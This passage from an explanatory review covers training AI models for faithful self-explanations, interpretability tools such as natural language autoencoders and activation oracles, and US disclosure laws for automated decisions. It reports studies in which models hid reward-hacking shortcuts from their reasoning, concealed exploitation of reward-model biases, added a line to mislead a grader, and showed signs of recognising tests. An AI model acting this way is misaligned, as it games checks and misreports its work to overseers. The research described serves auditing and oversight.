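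Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they are also "actionable", meaning that they help people make good decisions. For example, a language model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. The doctor can check those arguments against the patient's records even if they don't reflect how the model works. This approach makes sense when the model only gives advice. It helps much less when a model has already rejected someone's application, because the applicant wants to know the grounds for that decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still requires some way to test faithfulness.

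### Training models to name what changed their answers

Developers could also try to train models to explain their answers more faithfully. But nobody has a set of correct explanations to train on, because the correct explanation depends on what the particular model does.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) constructed approximately faithful explanations to train a model on. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and recorded how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. They treated the word that caused the largest drop as the most important, which might be "hate" if the model judges "I hate waking up early" to be negative. They then trained the model to name that word when asked. To test the result, they blanked out the word the model named in a new text and checked whether its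 answer changed.

On short messages labelled as positive or negative, this happened 14% of the time before training and 25.5% afterwards for the larger of two models. The constructed explanations passed the same test only about 30% of the time, presumably because many answers don't depend on any single word. When the model could name any number of words, training raised the rate from 23.4% to 43.5%. Training to name important words also made models better at rewriting a text so that their own answer would change. But some results got worse. On news articles, the smaller model's rate for naming single words fell from 24.8% to 19.9%.

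Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In their example, a question describes Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers insert the word "secretly", and the answer becomes that Jordan wanted to take credit. The explanation should now mention "secretly". If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should have left the word out. The reward for each explanation is

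$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the explanation mentions the inserted words exactly when they changed the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score is the correlation, across a whole data set, between whether an inserted word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions that word. Suppose inserted words change 50 answers out of 100, and the explanations mention them in 40 of those 50 cases and in 10 of the other 50. The correlation is 0.6. Explanations that mentioned every inserted word, or none, would score zero.

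Before trying rewards, Cheah and colleagues trained models to predict whether an insertion would change their own answer. The correlation between predictions and actual changes rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still did not mention the influential words in their explanations. A model can therefore learn to identify what affects its answers without disclosing it in its explanations.

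Reinforcement learning closed much of this gap. The correlation between changes and mentions rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on kinds of questions left out of training. The researchers also checked whether the models had learned to copy large parts of the question or to keep explanations short to avoid mistakes, and concluded that the models had done neither.

The improvement carried over poorly to other kinds of insertion. Cheah and colleagues used random neutral words in some training runs and phrases suggesting the user's opinion in others. Llama 3.1 8B showed some transfer from random words to opinions but none in the other direction, and Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction. This is a serious limit, because a user's opinion is the sort of influence readers would most want an explanation to disclose.

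### Training models to describe their own computations

These methods check only whether explanations match a model's behaviour. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on descriptions of what happens inside them. One task was to describe internal features, which are patterns in a model's activations that respond to certain inputs. A good description of a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" or "Paris" is "city names". The researchers took descriptions of many features in Llama 3.1 8B from existing analysis tools and trained several models to reproduce them. During training, each model's prompt contained the list of numbers that defines a feature, in place of a word.

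They then tested the models on 1,550 features that they had held back. Another language model scored how well each new description matched the existing one, from 0 to 100:

| Who or what described the features of Llama 3.1 8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor, after training | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, after training | 64 to 74 |
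| Qwen3-8B, from another developer, after training | 70 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40 |

The 70B model did better when the researchers first trained a conversion between its activations and those of the smaller model. The predecessor's score suggests that the benefit comes from having similar activations and doesn't require a model to describe itself. The differences were larger when the models described whole activations, which they had not seen in training. A separate measure was the correlation between the real activations and those implied by the description. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 0.50 on this measure, the 70B model at most 0.34, and Qwen 0.21.

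Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of replacing an activation or deleting part of the prompt. The deletion task resembles the early hint tests, since the model has to predict whether its answer would change without "Hint: B". Models again tended to explain themselves better than they explained other models.

These results are evidence that training can give a language model useful access to its own workings. But Li and colleagues note that this isn't strictly self-explanation, because the training changes the copy that writes the descriptions, not the model it describes. The descriptions used for training also came from other tools, so a model may learn those tools' mistakes. And describing one internal pattern is a much smaller task than explaining why a model rejected a job applicant, which may involve thousands of patterns.

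### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Training can also make explanations less faithful. Language models are rewarded in training for completing tasks, and they sometimes get the reward through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcuts.

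Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them increased from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 of them out of its written reasoning. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end and left out about 46. Someone who judged the model only by its written reasoning would have seen shortcuts fall from 89 to about 80 and thought its behaviour was improving, while the number of hidden shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

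This was one small run that did not produce any of Google's released models, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. But in a comparable Google run, where the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever applied the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions in the first run.

A law that judged explanations by their wording could have the same effect as Google's penalty. Suppose a regulator fined lenders whenever a model's stated reasons included the applicant's postcode. A developer could comply by training the model to leave postcodes out of its explanations, without changing any of its decisions. The regulator would then lose the evidence that had alerted it to the problem.

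A safer rule would reward agreement between explanations and behaviour, as Cheah and colleagues did. An inspector could change the postcode, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the postcode. But if developers knew the full list of changes in advance, they could train their models to explain only those correctly. The improvement in Cheah and colleagues' models carried over poorly to other kinds of insertion, so inspectors would need to choose some of the changes themselves and keep them secret until the test.

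## Turning a model's internal states into words

In Google's training run, the model learned to stop mentioning many of its shortcuts but kept taking them. An inspector who reads only what a model writes can miss this, so researchers have also tried to read its activations, the lists of numbers that represent its internal state. A language model calculates in successive stages called layers, and each layer produces one list, usually thousands of numbers long, for every token. Anyone who has the model can print these numbers, but they have no labels. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that turns an activation into a few lines of English. It had already used the method to examine new Claude models before their release.

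### Sparse autoencoders and the names of features

An earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks each activation into parts. An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In a sparse autoencoder, the code refers to a long list of learned features, only a few of which may be active at once. Each feature is itself a fixed list of numbers, and a weighted sum of the active ones approximates the activation:

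$$\text{activation} \approx 2.1 \times \text{feature 3,107} + 0.8 \times \text{feature 19,422} + \dots$$

Training rewards rebuilding the model's internal states accurately from a few features, whether or not people can understand those features. A person or another language model then has to read the texts that most activate feature 3,107 and work out what they have in common, such as mentions of Texas.

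Naming a feature inside a model raises the same problem as naming a cluster, since the algorithm supplies a number and some examples, and the name comes afterwards. The usual test of a feature's name is how well it predicts where the feature is active. Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a name can pass this test even if it describes something that only accompanies the real trigger. A feature called "Texas" might respond to cattle ranching, and nobody would notice as long as the test texts about Texas mentioned ranches.

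A stronger test is to change the feature and see what the model does. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Using a related tool, researchers found that a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the features had been named wrongly, the swap would probably not have had that effect. But this kind of analysis takes a lot of human work for each prompt.

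### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic's new method replaces the list of features with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study, called the verbaliser and the reconstructor. Training repeats these steps:

1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record one activation, typically from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
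2. The verbaliser receives this activation in its prompt, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one in step 1, reads the description and produces a new activation.
4. The training program compares the two activations. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the difference, and gives the verbaliser a higher reward the smaller the difference is.

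The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average of all activations, and 𝔼 means the average over many examples. If always guessing the average activation gives a mean squared error of 0.5, and rebuilding from the descriptions gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. Perfect rebuilding would score 1, and descriptions no more useful than the average would score 0.

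The formula doesn't require the description to be in English, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE rose. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on readable summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably use to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This stage brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's wording close to what it learned from the summaries. The final FVE for three Claude models was between 0.6 and 0.8.

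The researchers checked for a hidden code by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbaliser couldn't succeed by copying the original text, because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer. But the starting summaries were only Claude's guesses about what a model might be processing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

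### A planned rhyme and replies in Russian

In one case study, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", usually ending the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line.

To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, sometimes with odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When they instead replaced the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description,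 the rhyme didn't change. The experiment shows that the state affects the rhyme, but either the description captured that state imperfectly or the model stored part of its plan elsewhere.

The researchers also traced a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions of the model's internal states referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

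This is good evidence that the descriptions led to a correct explanation, because the faulty examples exist whether or not anybody trusts the tool. It is weaker evidence that the researchers needed the tool. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked at this case and three others from the same work, including the rhyme, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from an account of the behaviour alone.

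### The search for a hidden motive

An auditing test gives a clearer comparison with other tools. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Its training data included an invented Oxford study of 52 of these flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit most of them and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could question the model and had to find the motive that linked its odd habits.

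According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other tools for reading activations. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and descriptions of the activations mentioned "known reward model biases".

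The verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained traces of the invented study, even though the study wasn't in the texts used to train it as a verbaliser. The same would be true in a real audit. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the motive, while those from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not what linked them. When auditors could search the part of the training data that contained the study, they often found it almost immediately, and the descriptions didn't help.

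Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested in another way whether descriptions reveal what a model does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It was usually more accurate from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. However, the much larger Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either, so an auditor with a stronger model may need the descriptions less.

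### Invented details and the cost of reading

Descriptions often include things that are not in the original text. In the rhyme example, one description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes.

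Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model answered multiple-choice questions about each text, such as its topic or language, after reading only the description. The researchers separately checked each claim in the description against the text:

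| Model described | Correct answers from descriptions | Claims the text contradicted or did not support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 76% |

Some of the claims in the last column may be true of the model's processing, which the text wouldn't describe, but others are plain errors. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description included "Kristopher Ellis" among other names.

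A description can be mostly wrong and still useful, because a false detail may help the reconstructor. If a text is about Korean royal history, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty will move the rebuilt activation closer to the original than naming no king. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, both the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults tended to rise as rebuilding improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that, for the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as rebuilding improved.

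Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors with a short final phase of training, in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied these rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that long training could make the descriptions worse at indicating how the model had solved a maths problem, even as the rebuilt activations kept getting closer to the originals.

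The method also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, the main training took a day and a half on two machines with eight high-end processors each, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This helped them find invented facts, which left traces across a whole passage, but made them more likely to miss a secret word that showed up mainly at a single token.

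### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026 Šekrst and Geld raised a more basic objection, which would apply even if the descriptions had no invented details. They argue that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. In their example, a description says that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words to rebuild the activation. If we replaced the rest with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation, whether or not the claim was true.

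They are right that an FVE of 0.7 indicates how much of the activation can be recovered from its English description, not how many of the description's statements are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that their training does not require a description to relate to the activation's content. But they treat descriptions as hypotheses and test them by other means, so the objection has to be weighed against those tests.

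In some tests, other evidence backed up the descriptions. The training data confirmed the explanation for the Russian replies. In another test, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. The model was supposed to report the tool's result, but it reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and a separate analysis of its features supported this.

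Other tests are less conclusive. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. They interpret this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the altered activation may have worked like an extra instruction, in which case the state influenced the answer but was not necessarily a belief.

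The objection is strongest for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and didn't. It wrote nothing about being tested, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how often this happened, the researchers generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of the problems in a standard programming benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations.

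Nobody can observe whether the model recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when it should. It was higher in tests than in real use, tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic, and rose or fell when they pushed the activations towards or away from awareness. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks would pass the same checks. That seems correct, but the finding would still worry an auditor, because if a model behaves better whenever a prompt looks artificial, test results are misleading whether or not it believes it is being tested. To find out whether the state affects behaviour in this way, the auditor has to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes.

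Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, a team that included some of the method's developers, tested whether descriptions help people work out the causes of a model's behaviour. One example was a short piece of code that generates random numbers, which Gemma-3-27B misread in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the error. They collected many such experiments and had Claude Opus 4.8 predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or a third tool than with the conversation alone.

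The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. They stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. This supports Šekrst and Geld's view, at least for the two open models in the main test. The test may understate the tools' value in audits, because all the causes were in the prompt, where Opus 4.8 could see them. A motive learned in training would not appear there.

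Šekrst and Geld would keep the method but separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains it, and label every explanation as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. The test could follow the rhyme experiment, in which researchers edit the claim, change the activation to match and see whether the model behaves as the edited claim implies. They also want the rate of false claims about the text published with each audit, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check.

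### Activation oracles and their blind spots

The third tool in the prediction experiment, an activation oracle, answers questions about activations instead of writing an open-ended description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this with about a million examples. These included questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after a passage. For Qwen3-8B, training took only ten hours on one high-end processor.

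The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to play the game Taboo, in which the model hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On a task where models secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

A direct question can help an auditor who knows what to look for, but the oracle may also guess an answer from the question itself. If we ask whether a model is treating a user as Russian, "yes" is a plausible answer even when the activation contains no sign of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could shift their own oracles' scores by about 10%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from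 that, in which case an auditor could learn as much by reading the text. An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help much either, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) found that it was almost unrelated to whether the oracle was right.

Training an oracle on the particular model under investigation might seem likely to improve it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, including "leaf" and "moon", and then trained oracles on the activations of these versions. For models trained only to play the game and give hints, the oracles named the hidden word at these rates:

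| Oracle trained on | Hidden word named |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no hidden word | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model could often still find "moon", so the training had not damaged its general ability to read activations. A simple classifier could also detect the missing word in the oracle's own activations. The information had therefore reached the oracle, but it had learned not to put it into words. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the effect of the training in some of the oracle's middle layers, it became more likely to name the word.

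They tested only one base model and five words, and the difference was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret. Even so, the result suggests that if a developer trains a special reader for each new model, the training could hide whatever is always present in that model. As a precaution, the developer could also use a reader trained on an earlier version. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did something similar by subtracting the original model's activations from those of a Taboo model and having the autoencoder describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models.

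### Use in audits before release

Anthropic has used these tools on several models before release. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a training task in which the model was told not to use macros, a kind of coding shortcut, but used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. According to the descriptions, this line was meant to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model wrote nothing about a grader. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers also found apparent reasoning about graders during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, when neither the prompt nor the output mentioned a grader.

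Such findings gave the auditors places to look and reasons to distrust some good test results, but the release decisions rested on much more evidence. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used activation oracles and sparse autoencoder features as part of a wider alignment assessment. It found increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage, but none serious enough to affect its conclusions about deployment. In a separate risk document, Anthropic lists "exploratory interpretability" and tests of a model's ability to carry out sabotage among several kinds of evidence that the model could not have undermined its own assessment.

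None of these tools can certify that a model has no hidden motive. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions showed signs of this awareness less often than its own words did. Even descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention the suspicion. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read about a tool for what Anthropic's announcement calls "turning Claude's thoughts into text" will treat the lack of a suspicious description as proof of innocence.

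The auditing test shows how unsafe that would be. The auditors knew there was something to find and still missed the motive at least 85% of the time. If audits were independent and each had a 12% chance of finding the motive, at least one in a set of ten would find it about 72% of the time. But repeated audits of the same model would probably miss the same things, and the developer would have to work out which of the ten reports was right without knowing the true motive.

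## Colorado's 2026 law and other duties on developers

Anthropic examined its models with these tools voluntarily, but from 1 January 2027, companies that sell or use software for decisions such as hiring and lending in Colorado will be legally required to disclose information about that software. The state's draft regulations, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), give the example of an employer whose software picks 10 out of 87 job applicants for interviews. Suppose the employer (the "deployer") bought the software from a vendor (the "developer"), and one of the other 77 applicants asks why she wasn't picked. What the employer and the vendor must each do for her, and what the vendor must do for the employer, depends on where she applied.

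### Which decisions the Colorado law covers

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, lawmakers dropped a duty of reasonable care, compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and detailed disclosures to consumers. Those disclosures would have included the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law's start.

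The new law applies to technology that turns personal data into an output, such as a score or ranking, that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Such decisions concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The law excludes advertising, so it wouldn't cover cohorts like those in FLoC. Criminal justice is not on the list, so the law probably doesn't cover a score like COMPAS either. It also exempts fraud prevention, software that only summarises information for a person to review, and many insurers and health-care organisations that other rules already cover.

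An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking the candidates. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, asked for a higher threshold. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to how the state proposed to prove influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the Chamber's response to a revised draft of 6 October, Crenshaw (2026) writes that the state would presume influence if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the decision was consistent with it. The employer could rebut the presumption with evidence, such as records of an independent review.

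Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. He has a point, because if the software and a recruiter independently rejected 77 of the 87 applicants each, they would agree on about 80% of them by chance. But only the employer knows how its recruiter used the ranking, so it seems reasonable to make the employer produce the evidence.

### What the vendor and the employer must disclose

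The vendor has to give the employer:

- a general statement of the software's intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the vendor knows them;
- its known limitations and risks;
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and having a person review its output;
- any other information the employer reasonably needs to make its own disclosures.

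The employer must tell applicants that it uses such software, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must also describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and explain how to ask for more information. On request, the applicant can find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. She can correct factual errors in the data, but not scores or predictions. She can also ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

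Under the statute alone, the employer's explanation could be as short as "We used software to rank all applicants and interviewed the top ten." This describes the software's role without explaining why she ranked low. The statute does require that anyone who reviews the decision be able to find out the principal factors behind the output, but the applicant may never see them.

The employer may lack information too. It has to provide only those details about the software and data that the vendor gives it, and the vendor can withhold trade secrets as long as it tells the employer that it has done so.

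### The dispute over reasons

The statute requires Colorado's attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The August draft of those rules would restore much of what lawmakers had dropped. Employers would have to state the principal reasons for a rejection, and vague answers such as "internal standards" would not be allowed. If a reason is an inference, such as a guess about someone's socioeconomic status from their address and work history, the employer would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. The employer would also have to disclose any score that was a reason for the rejection, and any fact that led to an automatic rejection.

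Most importantly, an employer breaks the rules if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons why the software influenced the decision. This would let employers use the software only if they could explain individual results, which the statute doesn't clearly require. Crenshaw (2026) objected in an earlier letter for the Chamber, *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, that these provisions "effectively impose an explainability mandate" and in practice ban any system that can't produce individual explanations.

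He seems right about the effect, though a ban of this kind may be what applicants need. He argues that the statute requires only a description of the decision and the software's role. But the statute also requires the attorney general to ensure that people receive "meaningful and understandable information", which gives the state a reasonable basis for requiring reasons. The final rules will determine whether the requirement survives.

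The August draft is stricter with the employer than with the vendor. It says the vendor "should" include instructions, "as appropriate", for finding the primary factors behind an output. An employer could therefore violate the rules because its vendor had supplied too little information. The safest course for the employer would be not to buy software that doesn't come with reasons for each result.

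The draft's examples also show how little a stated reason may contain. In one, an employer tells a software developer that she was not promoted because of "your performance evaluation scores for the past 6 years and your technical assessment score". She learns which facts counted, but not how far she fell short. The rejected job applicant's result also depended on the other candidates. If she scored 61 and the tenth-ranked candidate scored 74, she would have needed more than 74 to take that place. The draft allows the employer to add information about the range of scores but doesn't require it.

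The draft also leaves a gap for the 77 rejected applicants, who could receive less of an explanation than if the employer had not used a background report. In that example, the software uses a report from a consumer reporting agency, such as a background check, so the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the employer to send a notice. The draft accepts this notice in place of Colorado's own if it also explains how to get details about the software and exercise the state rights. But the federal notice doesn't have to give the employer's reasons. It has to name the agency and state that the agency did not make the decision and can't explain it.

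Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. In October, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called them a positive step but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. An EPIC lawyer testified that many of the rules "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

Business groups asked for less disclosure and more time. The October draft still required employers to name each source of personal data, including a data broker's sources, and to provide scores and other inferences on request. Crenshaw wants employers to disclose only categories of sources, and argues that people could use the scores to reverse-engineer a model. One applicant's score would reveal very little about the model, but someone who collected many scores with the matching data could learn more. The Chamber also asked for the duties to start at least twelve months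 after the rules are final. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

### Who enforces the Colorado law

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general's office must give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. The law gives individuals no new right to sue. An applicant who received a vague or false explanation could complain, but unlike CK, who took D&B to court in Austria, she could not sue the employer under this law. She could still sue for discrimination under existing laws, and a court would then divide the fault between the vendor and the employer.

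Enforcement may be limited. Lawmakers gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the financial year in which the law takes effect and assumed it would need only 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. The department has other staff, but checking whether an explanation is true requires access to the software and time to test it.

### California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, but they often wouldn't cover the applicant's case. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only to businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as having about $28 million in annual revenue or handling the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. The software must also "substantially replace" human decision-making. The rules don't apply if a recruiter understands the ranking, considers it with other relevant information and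 has the authority to change the result. In Colorado, the same ranking could still count as a material influence.

If the employer rejected the bottom 77 without anyone looking at them, California law would entitle the applicant to more information than Colorado's statute does. Before using the software on her, the employer would have to explain which categories of information affect the output and what part people play in the decision. Afterwards, she could ask how the software had processed her information, including its parameters and specific output, and how the employer had used the result. The parameters would be more useful if the employer explained how they applied to her, since a list of weights could be as hard to interpret as the formula in CK's case.

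California also generally requires businesses to offer either a way to opt out of automated decisions or an appeal to a person who can overturn them. A hiring tool is exempt if the employer uses it only to assess an applicant's ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer relying on this exemption needs evidence about how well the tool works, and the vendor may hold much of it.

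### Reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But the regulation's official commentary allows brief reasons, so a lender can write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived at her address too briefly, or how much longer would have been enough.

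The commentary also describes two ways to choose the principal reasons from a points-based credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose she needs 60 points and gets 45:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
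| Income | 20 | 22 | 38 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 24 | 22 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 15 | 20 |

Her largest shortfall is in length of employment (14 points) when she is compared with people who narrowly passed, and in income (18 points) when she is compared with all applicants. Both methods comply and describe her score correctly, but the first is more useful to an applicant who wants to know how to qualify, because it compares her with people close to the threshold.

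A lender can't avoid the duty by using a model it doesn't understand, because Regulation B has no exception for complex models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, said so in a 2022 circular, but the duty doesn't depend on that circular.

The rule's long history is good evidence that lenders can give reasons for individual refusals, and applicants can sue lenders who don't. It is much weaker evidence that the reasons are faithful or help people get credit. A letter can omit a decisive reason, as with the benefit denials, and the applicant receives nothing she could use to test whether the listed factors lowered her score.

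None of this would help the rejected job applicant, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only credit.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

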